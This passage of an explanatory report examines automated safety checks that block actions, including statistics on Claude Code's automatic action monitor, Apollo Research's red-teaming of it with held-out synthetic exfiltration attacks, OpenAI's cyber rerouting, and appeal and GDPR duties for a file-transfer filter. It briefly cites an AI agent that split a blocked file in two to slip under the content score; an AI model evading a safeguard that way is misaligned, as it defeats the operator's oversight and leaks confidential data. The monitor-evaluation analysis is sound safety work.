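| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 0.4% corresponds to about 40 blocked actions. Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided which of the 10,000 were harmless. If it treated all of them as harmless, 0.4% is the share of all actions that were blocked, and the false-block rate is probably a little lower. The article also says that most actions, such as reading files, never reach the check because earlier rules allow them. If the 10,000 include such actions, the check wrongly blocks more than 0.4% of the harmless actions it examines.

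Anthropic doesn't report how common dangerous actions are, so the share of blocks that are wrong is unknown. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the check would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones out of every 10,000, so more than four blocks in five would be wrong. If one in 100 were dangerous, about a third would be wrong. Anthropic argues that false blocks do little harm because Claude usually tries another way. That is a fair argument for a coding agent, but it would be a poor one if a false block made a customer wait two days for a file to go out.

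Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It is about 9 misses in 52, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. There may be many of these, since testers in Anthropic's later study refused few of the planted dangerous commands. If unnoticed actions are also harder for the check to recognise, its real miss rate is above 17%.

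The 52 cases also guided the system's design. Anthropic tuned the quick filter on them and reports that the check did worse on them when it saw more of Claude's own text, which supported Anthropic's choice of what to show the check. A system usually does better on such cases than on new ones.

The 5.7% has a much narrower interval, roughly 4% to 7%, but all 1,000 synthetic cases behind it are attempts to send data outside, many of them disguised. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, by contrast, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Testing more synthetic leaks would make the 5.7% more precise, but it wouldn't show how often the check wrongly assumes the user's agreement.

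In August 2026, Anthropic added a comparison from ordinary use. Among sessions in which people approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the automatic check. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The sessions were from May and June and came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Anthropic included only sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review, and a model graded them.

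The flagging makes the comparison hard to interpret. Suppose there are 10,000 manual and 10,000 automatic sessions, with serious harm in 24 of each, and the pipeline flags all the harmful ones. If it flags about 380 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of them contain serious harm. If it flags 1,000 automatic sessions, perhaps because a blocked attempt also looks suspicious, only 2.4% of them do. The published gap would then appear even though the two modes were equally safe. The opposite bias is possible too, in which case the automatic check is safer than the figures suggest. Users also choose their mode, and those who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work.

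Anthropic gives no session counts, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for either percentage. A random sample of all sessions in each mode, flagged or not, would remove the bias from flagging. But if serious harm were as rare as in this example, Anthropic would have to grade thousands of sessions to find a handful of cases.

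## Changing the weights without fitting them to past decisions

Somebody guessed the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before the check had scored any transfers. After the complaint about T-7731, the company could move 0.05 of weight from content to account history. With those weights, the transfer would have scored 0.574 and gone through. But the weights apply to every transfer, so changing them to let this one through could block others.

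A stronger reason to reconsider the weights is that better ones can reduce both false blocks and missed harms, because they change which transfers score high. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Most of the obvious ways of using the log to find better weights fail.

### Labels that come from the check

The log labels every transfer "blocked" or "allowed". Suppose an analyst uses software to find the weights that best predict these labels. The current weights and threshold determined every label, so the software returns weights in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2, or very nearly, and they predict practically all 100,000 labels. The analyst may report that the data confirm the current weights, but the same analysis would have confirmed weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 if the company had started with those.

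Near-perfect agreement between scores and labels should make the analyst suspicious, since three rough signals don't predict real harm that well. Labels that depend only partly on the score are harder to spot. Reviewers who see the score tend to agree with it, as described earlier. Past blocks can also raise a customer's account-history score, so that history then predicts blocks. The analyst should trace every label to its origin and discard any that depends on the score.

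### Fitting to blocked cases only

Labels from reviewers who read the blocked files without seeing the score aren't circular, but blocked transfers are still a selected group. Here are 400 invented transfers, all with an account-history score of 0.5. The content and destination scores are unrelated, because half the transfers at each content score have a risky destination.

| Content | Destination | Decision score | Result | Transfers | Harmful |
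|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.44 | Allowed | 100 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.64 | Blocked | 100 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | Blocked | 100 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | Blocked | 100 | 80 |

Among the 300 blocked transfers, every one with the lower content score has a risky destination, because nothing else could have put it over the threshold. Only half of those with the higher content score have a risky destination. The correlation between the two signals is zero across all 400 transfers and −0.5 among the blocked ones.

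This can reverse what a signal appears to mean. Across all 400 transfers, 50% of those with high content scores are harmful, compared with 30% of the others. Among the blocked transfers, the figures are 50% and 60%, so a high content score seems to lower the risk. An analyst who looked at one signal at a time would reduce the content weight, even though a high content score adds 20 percentage points of risk at either destination.

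Fitting both signals together recovers the right effects in this table, but it can fail if the block also depended on something missing from the log, such as a reviewer's private knowledge. The company can look for the problem without knowing any outcomes, because the log also holds component scores for allowed transfers. If two signals are unrelated across the whole month but negatively related among blocked transfers, the analyst shouldn't judge either signal from the blocked transfers alone.

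### The luckiest of 200

Suppose the company tries 200 sets of weights on 52 known harmful transfers, and each set would catch 83% of harm in the long run. A typical set catches 43 of the 52. But each has about a 0.4% chance of catching 50 or more by luck, so there is a 57% chance that at least one of the 200 does. The best set will usually appear to catch about 50 of the 52, or 96%, and next month it will go back to 83%. This calculation assumes the sets' results are independent. Real sets overlap, since weights of 0.50 and 0.51 produce nearly the same decisions, so the exaggeration is smaller.

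The 83% and the 52 cases come from the test of Claude Code's automatic check described earlier. Anthropic describes comparing three versions of what the check could see. With only three versions, all equally good, luck would raise the best result from 43 catches to about 45 or 46. Anthropic also didn't choose the version that missed least, which saw the agent's actions but not the user's messages and blocked things users had plainly asked for.

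A lucky winner usually shows itself when its lead shrinks on new data, but by then the company has already chosen it. A stricter test at the time of choosing helps. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a fraud check, built on payment data from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, in which a language model proposes new blocking rules each week. A separate program calculates what share of the payments a rule would newly block were fraudulent. It then compares the low end of the margin of error with a threshold tied to how often the existing blocks are right.

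If the file-transfer company set the threshold at 60%, its current share of correct blocks, a rule that was right in 8 of 10 new blocks would fail because the low end of its range is 54%. A rule that was right in 80 of 100 would pass, with a low end of 73%. Even so, if the company tested 200 rules that were each right exactly 60% of the time, about ten would pass by luck. Tan and colleagues also limit how many rules can enter each week and re-examine all of them weekly.

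### Using one test set too often

A standard precaution is to choose weights on one set of cases and test them on another. This becomes less effective if the analyst keeps reusing the same test set.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues show how much a test score can overstate accuracy when the test data also helped build the model. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label decided by a coin flip, so no method could predict the label on new records better than chance. They split the records into a training half and a test half. A simulated analyst kept the numbers that seemed related to the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a simple vote. The vote was right over 63% of the time on both halves, but only half the time on new records.

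The analyst's mistake was to use the test half both to choose the numbers and to judge the result. Dwork and colleagues note that two common remedies, cross-validation and the bootstrap, wouldn't have helped, because each would still use the same data for choosing and judging.

Their own remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the test set:

1. The analyst submits a result, and the program compares its value on the training data with its value on the test data.
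2. If the two are close, the program returns the training figure, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the test set.
3. If they are far apart, the program returns the test figure with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, and when Dwork and colleagues added 20 numbers that did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. But Thresholdout needs a lot of data. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, one condition in their proof alone requires about 1,900 cases. To measure the share of harm caught, all of those cases would have to be harmful transfers, and the company has about 800 a month even if it finds every one. Collecting a new random sample before each change of weights is simpler, and the company's reviewers already draw one every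 month.

### New weights change the next month's data

Each set of weights also affects which outcomes the company sees afterwards. The best-known model of this comes from predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to choose where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents the records as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines where the officer goes. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added to the urn, so the officer is more likely to be sent back there.

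If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second. If the rates are equal, the long-run split is random and depends on how many balls of each colour the model started with. With figures from two parts of Oakland, California, the simulation also ended up sending every patrol to one part, when the right share was 56.7%. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it.

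The remedy is to discount each record by how likely the system was to look where the incident was found. If officers spend 90% of their days in one area and 10% in the other, the operator discards 90% of the incidents found in the first and 10% of those found in the second. Weighting released transfers by their release probability follows the same principle. In simulations, the remedy brought patrols back to about the right split, though with a lot of noise. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and acknowledge that the remedy may fail otherwise.

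The file-transfer company could create either of two opposite feedback loops, depending on which files it learns from. If its reviewers read only blocked files, they find only the kinds of harm that the current weights already catch, and each refit reinforces those weights. If the company learns only from allowed files that later leaked, nearly all of them will have low content scores, because the check blocked the files with high ones. The content score then looks unimportant, so the company lowers its weight. Harmful files with high content scores start getting through, and the next refit raises the weight again. Weights that swing back and forth with each refit are a sign of the second loop.

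*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of these effects. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites evidence that house-price estimates from Zillow, a US property website, affected sale prices. Acting on a prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes medical predictions meant to help doctors prevent the predicted illness, so a useful warning can look like an error afterwards.

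Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model, but a stable model need not be the best one. In a version of their example with numbers filled in, risky borrowers default at a rate of 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the bank's forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is exactly right, because it adds 5 points, and retraining does not change it. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error, because it pushes the default rate to about 77%, and outcomes are easier to predict when they are less evenly split. A bank that judged its model only by this error would prefer the forecast that caused more defaults. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is possible however predictions affect the data, and shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

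Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about repeated retraining. He assumes that the average outcome has two parts:

average outcome = α × stable signal + β × current prediction

The stable signal is whatever doesn't depend on the model. If every label copies the check's own score, α is 0 and β is 1, and every retraining reproduces the old model. If a tenth of the labels come from reviewers who haven't seen the score and the rest still copy it, α is 0.1 and β is 0.9. Each round of retraining then closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the model and the reviewers' judgments, leaving 28% of it after twelve monthly rounds. Hardt proves that a sufficient penalty on large predictions makes retraining settle on the signal, up to a scale factor, even when the model's influence is much stronger than the signal.

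His result doesn't help the company, though. It requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the labelled data, and a check that blocks everything above 0.60 removes those cases unless somebody reviews or releases a few. The stable signal may also reflect something other than harm. If reviewers are consistently harsher on Polish files, the retrained model will learn that too.

Tan and colleagues replayed nine weeks of real Coinbase payments, about 5% of them fraudulent, through three language models. In one version, the model kept notes in ordinary language on its past results and read them before later decisions. The share of payments blocked rose from 8.6% to 41% with one model, from 5.1% to 32% with another and from 6% to 15% with the third. Because of selective labels, the known mistakes are mostly missed frauds, so lessons from them favour blocking more. When a separate program tested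 each proposed rule against past outcomes, the block rates stayed between 4.6% and 6.4%. The replay can't show how fraudsters or customers would have responded. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier work that found a related effect, in which a model that people rely on too heavily produces more false positives after retraining on cases it had already judged.

### People who learn what the check scores

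Customers also change their behaviour in response to the check. The agent that split a blocked file in two lowered its content score without making the data less confidential. Someone else could open a new account to escape a bad history. Perdomo and colleagues treat such behaviour as a special case of performative prediction, and their guarantees assume that a small change in the model produces only a small change in the data. That assumption is doubtful near a hard threshold, because a customer has good reason to alter a file that scores 0.61 but no reason to alter one that scores 0.40.

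More transfers scoring just below 0.60 than just above it would be one sign that customers are adapting. Some adaptation is welcome, because a customer who removes patients' names from a file before sending it lowers the content score and makes the file safer. If reviewers find that transfers just below the threshold are becoming more harmful, customers are probably disguising files rather than making them safer.

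An attacker can also manipulate the log. She could send hundreds of harmless files that look confidential and successfully appeal every block, so that the next refit lowers the content weight, and then send the confidential file she wants to get through. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) surveys systems that filter security alerts, some of which feed analysts' verdicts back into the filters. It finds no established, auditable way to do this without gradually suppressing too much or leaving blind spots that attackers control. The company can at least limit how much any one customer's cases count in a refit, and check whether a few accounts supplied most of the evidence for a change.

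### Leaving the weights alone is also a choice

The original weights may still be wrong. Nobody tested 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their effect changes when the models that produce the scores change. If an upgrade halves the spread of the content scores, content counts half as much even though its weight is still 0.5.

Tan and colleagues also compared two copies of a conventional fraud model, one trained once and the other retrained periodically, with both set to block 5% of payments. The retrained copy caught about 4 percentage points more of the fraud, and its blocks were right about 4 points more often. During a burst of 206 frauds, it caught 9 points more, but it caught about two fewer of 55 high-value frauds. *SHERLOCK* (2025), a system for managing risk in online retail, starts retraining automatically when a seven-day average of its main performance measure falls by 5%. Over 90 days, its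 performance decayed, recovered after updates and then levelled off. Changes in the fraud itself may explain part of that pattern.

Tuning the weights is most justified when something is badly wrong, such as a signal that has stopped predicting harm. Small adjustments may gain very little. Equal weights were close to the best in Anthropic's classifier experiments, and when many settings perform almost equally well, chance mostly determines which one scores highest.

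### A safer order of work

Before anyone opens the log, the company should write down what would count as an improvement. For example, it might count a missed harm as nine times as bad as a false block, require new weights to lower the weighted total of these errors, and forbid the false-block rate for files in any language from rising by more than a quarter. It should also decide how many settings the analyst may try. If people choose these conditions after seeing the results, they can make almost any change look successful.

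The analyst then splits the data by time, choosing weights on earlier months and testing them on later ones. A random split could put one half of the agent's divided file in each set, so the test would include a case the analyst had in effect already seen. The split must also allow for late outcomes, since it can take 30 to 180 days to learn whether a fraud decision was right, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). Tan and colleagues therefore let each week's rules use only outcomes from at least two weeks earlier, and scored each week once, without revising it later. At the file-transfer company, however, reviewers must judge most blocked files within 90 days, before the retention plan deletes them.

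For the final test, the company needs a random sample of transfers from the later months, including blocked ones. Reviewers label the sample specifically for this test, and the people choosing the weights must not see it. An outside party can hold it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, held back a test set in this way when it tested Claude Code's automatic check with synthetic attacks. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and after Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo retested it on a separate set that Anthropic had never had access to. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the original had caught.

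Anthropic also reports that the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure combines the hidden attacks with the ones it had seen. The result on the hidden set is better evidence. If the check had originally missed 12% of that set, the changes would lower that to about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. The hidden attacks were still of the kinds Apollo invents, and the published results don't include how many more harmless actions the stronger check blocked.

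If the new weights pass, the company should run them beside the old ones without using them to block transfers. If only the weights change, it can start by rescoring last month's log, which already contains the component scores. Suppose it tries weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and resets the threshold so that they would also block 1,000 transfers. Of those, 850 were also blocked under the old weights. The new weights would block 150 transfers that the old ones allowed, and allow 150 that the old ones blocked.

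Reviewers should read those 300 files, since both versions make the same decision on all the others. The reviewers shouldn't know which version blocked which file.

| | Transfers | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly blocked | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| Newly released | 150 | 45 | 105 |

The new weights would reduce missed harmful transfers from 198 to 168 and false blocks from 400 to 370, lowering the total cost from 2,182 to 1,882. The margin of error on the 30 additional harmful transfers stopped is about 21 either way, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If the harmful counts had been 65 and 55, the company couldn't have told the two versions apart.

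Disagreements can also show what a replacement would lose. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) reports a five-month trial of a new model beside a company's existing detection rules. Investigators confirmed 23 of the 173 alerts they reviewed from the model (13%) and 71 of the 1,925 they reviewed from the rules (4%). Of the model's 23 confirmed alerts, 19 had been missed by the queue for the rules' most serious alerts. With so little overlap, replacing the rules with the more precise model might have meant losing many of the rules' 71 confirmed alerts.

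The company still has to check its condition on languages. Suppose 5,000 of the month's harmless transfers contain Polish files:

| Harmless transfers | Number | False blocks, old weights | False blocks, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish files | 5,000 | 40 (0.8%) | 70 (1.4%) |
| All others | 94,202 | 360 (0.38%) | 300 (0.32%) |

The new weights fail the test, although they produce fewer false blocks overall. They count the content score more heavily, so if the content model scores Polish files too high, they magnify that error. The company should correct the content model and repeat the test on new data rather than search for weights that happen to hide its error.

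Checks like this are often harder to carry out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that outcomes may arrive too late, and that data protection law may prevent an operator from collecting the sensitive attributes it needs for the comparison. Error rates can also improve because the people affected by the errors leave. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes non-native speakers who stop using products that work badly for them. If Polish customers leave after too many false blocks, the number of false blocks on Polish files will fall, so the company should track how many Polish files it receives as well as the error rate.

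Once a later version passes and a named person approves it, the company can apply it to 5% of customers, chosen at random, and then to more. It should assign whole customers rather than single transfers, so that an agent can't retry until it reaches the more lenient version. At 5%, the new weights would block about 50 transfers a month, which is too few to confirm a small improvement but enough to notice if blocks double. The trial is also the first chance to see how customers respond, since tests on old data can't show this. Before starting the trial, the company should decide which results would make it stop.

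Blocks made during the trial may have entered customers' account histories, where they would keep raising scores even after the company restores the old weights. The company can use the weights in each record to find those entries and remove the ones that came from wrong blocks.

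## Explaining a block to the person affected and correcting it

The customer can't dispute the block of 14 May until she knows about it. Her AI agent requested the transfer, so the error message went to the agent, which may try again without telling her. The company should notify her directly, identify the transfer, give the main reason for the block, and explain how to appeal by 13 July, when her 60 days end.

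The decision record described earlier has no field for this notice, so the company needs a linked record of when it sent the notice, to whom and in what words. Otherwise, if she appeals in August and says that nobody told her, the company can't show that the 60 days began.

### When users have to find out for themselves

A block that only makes a service worse is easy to miss. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding tool Codex, and for the first time applied its safeguards for models with "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors look for suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a less cyber-capable model.

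On 12 February, a subscriber noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different. They turned on detailed logging in their own copy of the software and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model that had answered. In *Ask HN* (2026), a forum post, they asked whether others had seen the same thing, and they later reported that the switch had happened again even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

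OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may flag work unrelated to security. When it wrote *Cyber Safety*, only the latest test version of its command-line program notified users of the switch, though OpenAI promised notices in all versions within days. It expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and said it was still calibrating the classifiers. It did not give a specific cause for the wrong flags or say how many users were affected. Some people discussing the switch online blamed a bug. If they were right, correcting the error would mean finding every account the bug affected, whereas a badly set threshold would need recalibrating.

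A small share of rerouted traffic can also include every request from a few users. If 1,000 users each send 100 requests a day and the system reroutes everything from five of them, it affects only 0.5% of traffic, but those five users can't use the model they chose at all. OpenAI planned to replace most of its account-level checks with checks on individual requests, which would reduce this problem.

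The notices that did appear weren't much help to anyone who wanted to contest a flag. Vaughan (2026) quotes one in a personal blog post, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*: "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk. Responses may take longer." A user can't tell from this which requests the monitors flagged, or that a different model might answer. Vaughan also describes an April 2026 report from a user whom the system had flagged during routine work on the layout of their own software. OpenAI's staff thanked the user and said the report would help them tune the classifier. That may help later users, but it doesn't settle whether this flag was wrong.

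Blocked users could regain access by joining a programme that verifies their identity. This makes some sense, because intent is hard to judge from a request alone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing software or someone planning an attack. But verifying a user's identity doesn't involve reviewing the flag that led to the block.

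OpenAI's later rules for outside developers are clearer. When OpenAI temporarily revokes access, requests return an error with the code "cyber_policy", so the developer at least knows why the requests failed. If the developer gives each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI may revoke access for just one user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access because of one person.

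### From a sum to a reason

For the blocked transfer, the company can explain the arithmetic exactly. Content contributed 0.41, destination 0.18 and account history 0.02, and these add up to 0.61 with nothing left over. It can also calculate which small changes would have let the file through:

| One change, everything else the same | Decision score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Content score 0.79 instead of 0.82 | 0.595 | Allowed |
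| Destination score 0.56 instead of 0.60 | 0.598 | Allowed |
| Account-history score 0.04 instead of 0.10 | 0.598 | Allowed |

These statements are accurate because the check adds the three scores with fixed weights and no fixed rule applied. They may still be useless to the customer, who can choose another address but can't directly choose a destination score of 0.56. If the company runs destination model 2.0 on the recipient's work address instead of his private mailbox and gets 0.30, it can tell her that sending the same file there would have scored 0.52 and gone through.

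The size of a contribution can also mislead her about what was unusual. Suppose she sends a file to the same mailbox every week, and last week's scored 0.22, with 0.04 for the content and the same 0.18 for the destination. The content then accounts for the whole increase over her usual transfers.

Account history made the smallest contribution but may be the easiest to challenge. If the violation on file belongs to another customer, the correct history score is 0, the total is 0.59, and the check should have allowed the transfer. The blocked customer is the person most likely to spot that mistake, so the company should show her the entries it used.

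The arithmetic doesn't explain the content model's score of 0.82, and that model may combine thousands of features in ways no short list can describe. The company can test the model by removing parts of the file and scoring the rest. If the content score falls to 0.40 without a column of bank account numbers but stays at 0.82 without a list of names, the column probably raised the score. This test can miss causes. If either of two columns is enough to produce 0.82, removing one at a time doesn't change the score. Like a replay, the test also requires the stored file and a copy of model 4.2.

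The test doesn't show whether the numbers were confidential either. They could be made-up examples in a training manual. A useful notice therefore gives the customer something she can confirm or deny:

> Our automatic check stopped your file because it appears to contain bank account numbers and you addressed it to a private mailbox. A violation recorded on your account in March also counted toward this decision. If the numbers are only examples, if you have permission to send them, or if the violation isn't yours, please tell us and a person will look at the file.

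### What EU data protection law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

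A company may still have these duties if it supplies only a score and leaves the decision to someone else. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay, and lenders decided whether to offer them credit. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it, in the words of *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR*, a summary by the law firm Matheson. By the same reasoning, a supplier that sends a score of "0.61" to a business whose staff almost always follow the score may be making the decision, even though the supplier never blocks anything.

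The file-transfer check blocks without human involvement, so whether Article 22 applies depends mostly on how the block affects the person. A two-day delay to a holiday photo almost certainly isn't significant enough, but a delay that makes someone miss the deadline for a benefits claim might be.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is about what the person affected must be told. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the city authority in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

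A second court appointed an expert, who said Dun & Bradstreet should disclose at least CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

The CJEU held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, but it didn't adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right. She must be able to understand which of her data the firm used. For profiling like this, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the score she received differed from the one behind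 the refusal, the firm must also explain the difference.

For the file-transfer company, the work-address example comes closer to this standard than the statement about 0.56, because it describes a change in the facts rather than in a score. The words "actually applied" also mean that the company needs the decision log. If it explained the May block with the weights it adopted later (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), it would give the customer a score of 0.68, which the check never used.

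Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets excused it from disclosing more. Under the judgment, a firm that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person can see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. Another would let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposal will change these rights only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. The amendment that postponed the AI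 Act's logging duties is a separate law. The company should check the text in force before it finalizes its notices.

### What an operator can reasonably withhold

Operators have a good reason to keep some details secret. If the company tells a data thief that a content score of 0.79 would have passed, he knows how little he has to change. But he can also find this out by trying many versions of a file, as the agent did when it split one in two. An honest customer usually has one file and no reason to experiment, so secrecy may leave her knowing less than the thief.

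The company can decide separately for each kind of information:

| Information | Use to the blocked customer | Use to an evader | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which transfer the check blocked, and when | She can appeal | Little, since he can see that the file failed | Customer, at once |
| Account-history entries | She can correct mistakes | Little | Customer |
| Main reason in words | She can send relevant evidence | Some | Customer |
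| Her component scores and total | She can check the explanation | Some, especially over many attempts | Customer, if she asks |
| Weights, threshold and model details | Little without expert help | Considerable | Reviewer, and an authority or court in a dispute |

The fourth row favours disclosure because the CJEU treats a person's credit profile as something she can obtain through the right of access. A company that wants to withhold her scores as trade secrets should expect to defend its claim before an authority or court.

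In the Codex case, the argument for secrecy doesn't justify hiding the change of model. OpenAI could tell a user that GPT-5.2 was answering without revealing which words had triggered the monitor. An immediate notice would help an attacker test different wordings, but an attacker who knew where to look could already find the model's name in the request logs. Most ordinary users wouldn't think to check there.

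### Complaints and reversals

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, with some exceptions, to give reasons when they restrict a user's content or account because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. Restrictions include removing a post and showing it to fewer people. The service must state the relevant facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and how the user can challenge the decision, but it doesn't have to disclose a score or threshold.

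Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain, free of charge, and forbids platforms from using only automated means to decide complaints. Small companies are generally exempt. The file-transfer company isn't an online platform, because it delivers files to chosen recipients rather than publishing them. If it were a platform without an exemption, its 60-day appeal limit would be too short, and deleting blocked files after 90 days would often remove the evidence before a complaint arrived.

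Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci studied the 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, from September 2023. They compared the records with the platforms' transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of them at X. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million records from November 2023 and concluded that the format leaves platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclose. The records show whether a platform reports using automation, but they contain neither the post nor the score, so an outsider can't use them to judge whether a decision was right.

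YouTube published figures on reversals in August 2020, and Meta's Oversight Board included some in its first annual report. The European Commission has also reported figures for the independent bodies that settle disputes under the Digital Services Act.

| Who decided, and when | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, January to March 2020 | 166,000 appeals | 41,000 (25%) |
| YouTube, April to June 2020 | More than 325,000 appeals | About 160,000 (about half) |
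| Oversight Board, October 2020 to December 2021 | 20 decisions about Meta | 14 (70%) |
| EU dispute bodies, January to June 2025 | More than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | 52% of closed cases |

YouTube's reversal rate on appeal doubled to about 50% after it sent reviewers home during the pandemic and relied more on automatic removal, accepting that it would take down more harmless videos. It removed about 11.4 million videos in the second quarter. About 3% of those removals were appealed, and YouTube reinstated about 1.4% of the removed videos. Neither the 50% nor the 1.4% is the share of removals that were wrong. The Oversight Board's 70% reversal rate is even less representative, because the board picks difficult cases. The board also reported that Meta, asked to review 130 shortlisted cases again, found its original decision wrong in 51.

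A low reversal rate doesn't show that blocks were right, partly because people who appeal are an unrepresentative group, as described earlier. The operator's review method can also lower the rate. Suppose 100 customers appeal to the file-transfer company and 80 of their blocks were wrong. A reviewer who opens every file and investigates the sender's rights might reverse all 80. If the company instead runs the files through content model 4.2 again, it will get the same scores and reverse none. If it asks customers for evidence but has told them only that it "detected a risk", perhaps 20 of the 80 will guess what to send, and the reversal rate will be 20%.

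The log should record what a customer was told before they appealed, what evidence they sent, and whether the reviewer opened the file or only confirmed the score. With those fields, an auditor can compare reversal rates between appeals that received a full review and those that didn't.

### Correcting the decision and its effects

When the reviewer overturns the block on 16 May, the company writes the new record, releases the file and checks with the delivery system that the file went out. Under the retention plan, it also removes the block from the customer's account history that day, but by then the block may already have affected another decision.

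Suppose the block raised her account-history score from 0.10 to 0.30, and on 15 May she sent a second file with a content score of 0.80 and a destination score of 0.50. The check added 0.40, 0.15 and 0.06, got 0.61 and blocked the file. With the correct history score of 0.10, the total would have been 0.57, too low to block the file. The company can find such errors only if each record shows which history entries went into the score, so that it can recalculate every later decision that used the mistaken entry. It should then release the second file without waiting for her to appeal again.

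The same error may have affected other people. If the reviewer finds that the account numbers in the first file were examples from a widely used training manual, the company can search the month's records for the file's hash to find exact copies. To find edited copies, it has to look through the blocked files it still holds. If it finds 12 other blocks with the same cause, it should tell all 12 customers that the block was a mistake, even if only one of them appealed. It should also ask whether they still want the file sent, because a recipient may have changed jobs or the customer may have sent a newer version another way.

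## Deciding who answers for a wrong decision

The company has released the customer's harmless file and removed the block from her account history, but nobody has answered for the mistake. Several people and firms contributed to the two-day delay.

| Who could answer | For what | Record that connects them to transfer T-7731 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the content model | Giving a harmless file 0.82 | Model version, hash of the file, the supplier's signed response |
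| The company, as deployer | Letting a score block files before a person looks at them | Decision to put the check into use |
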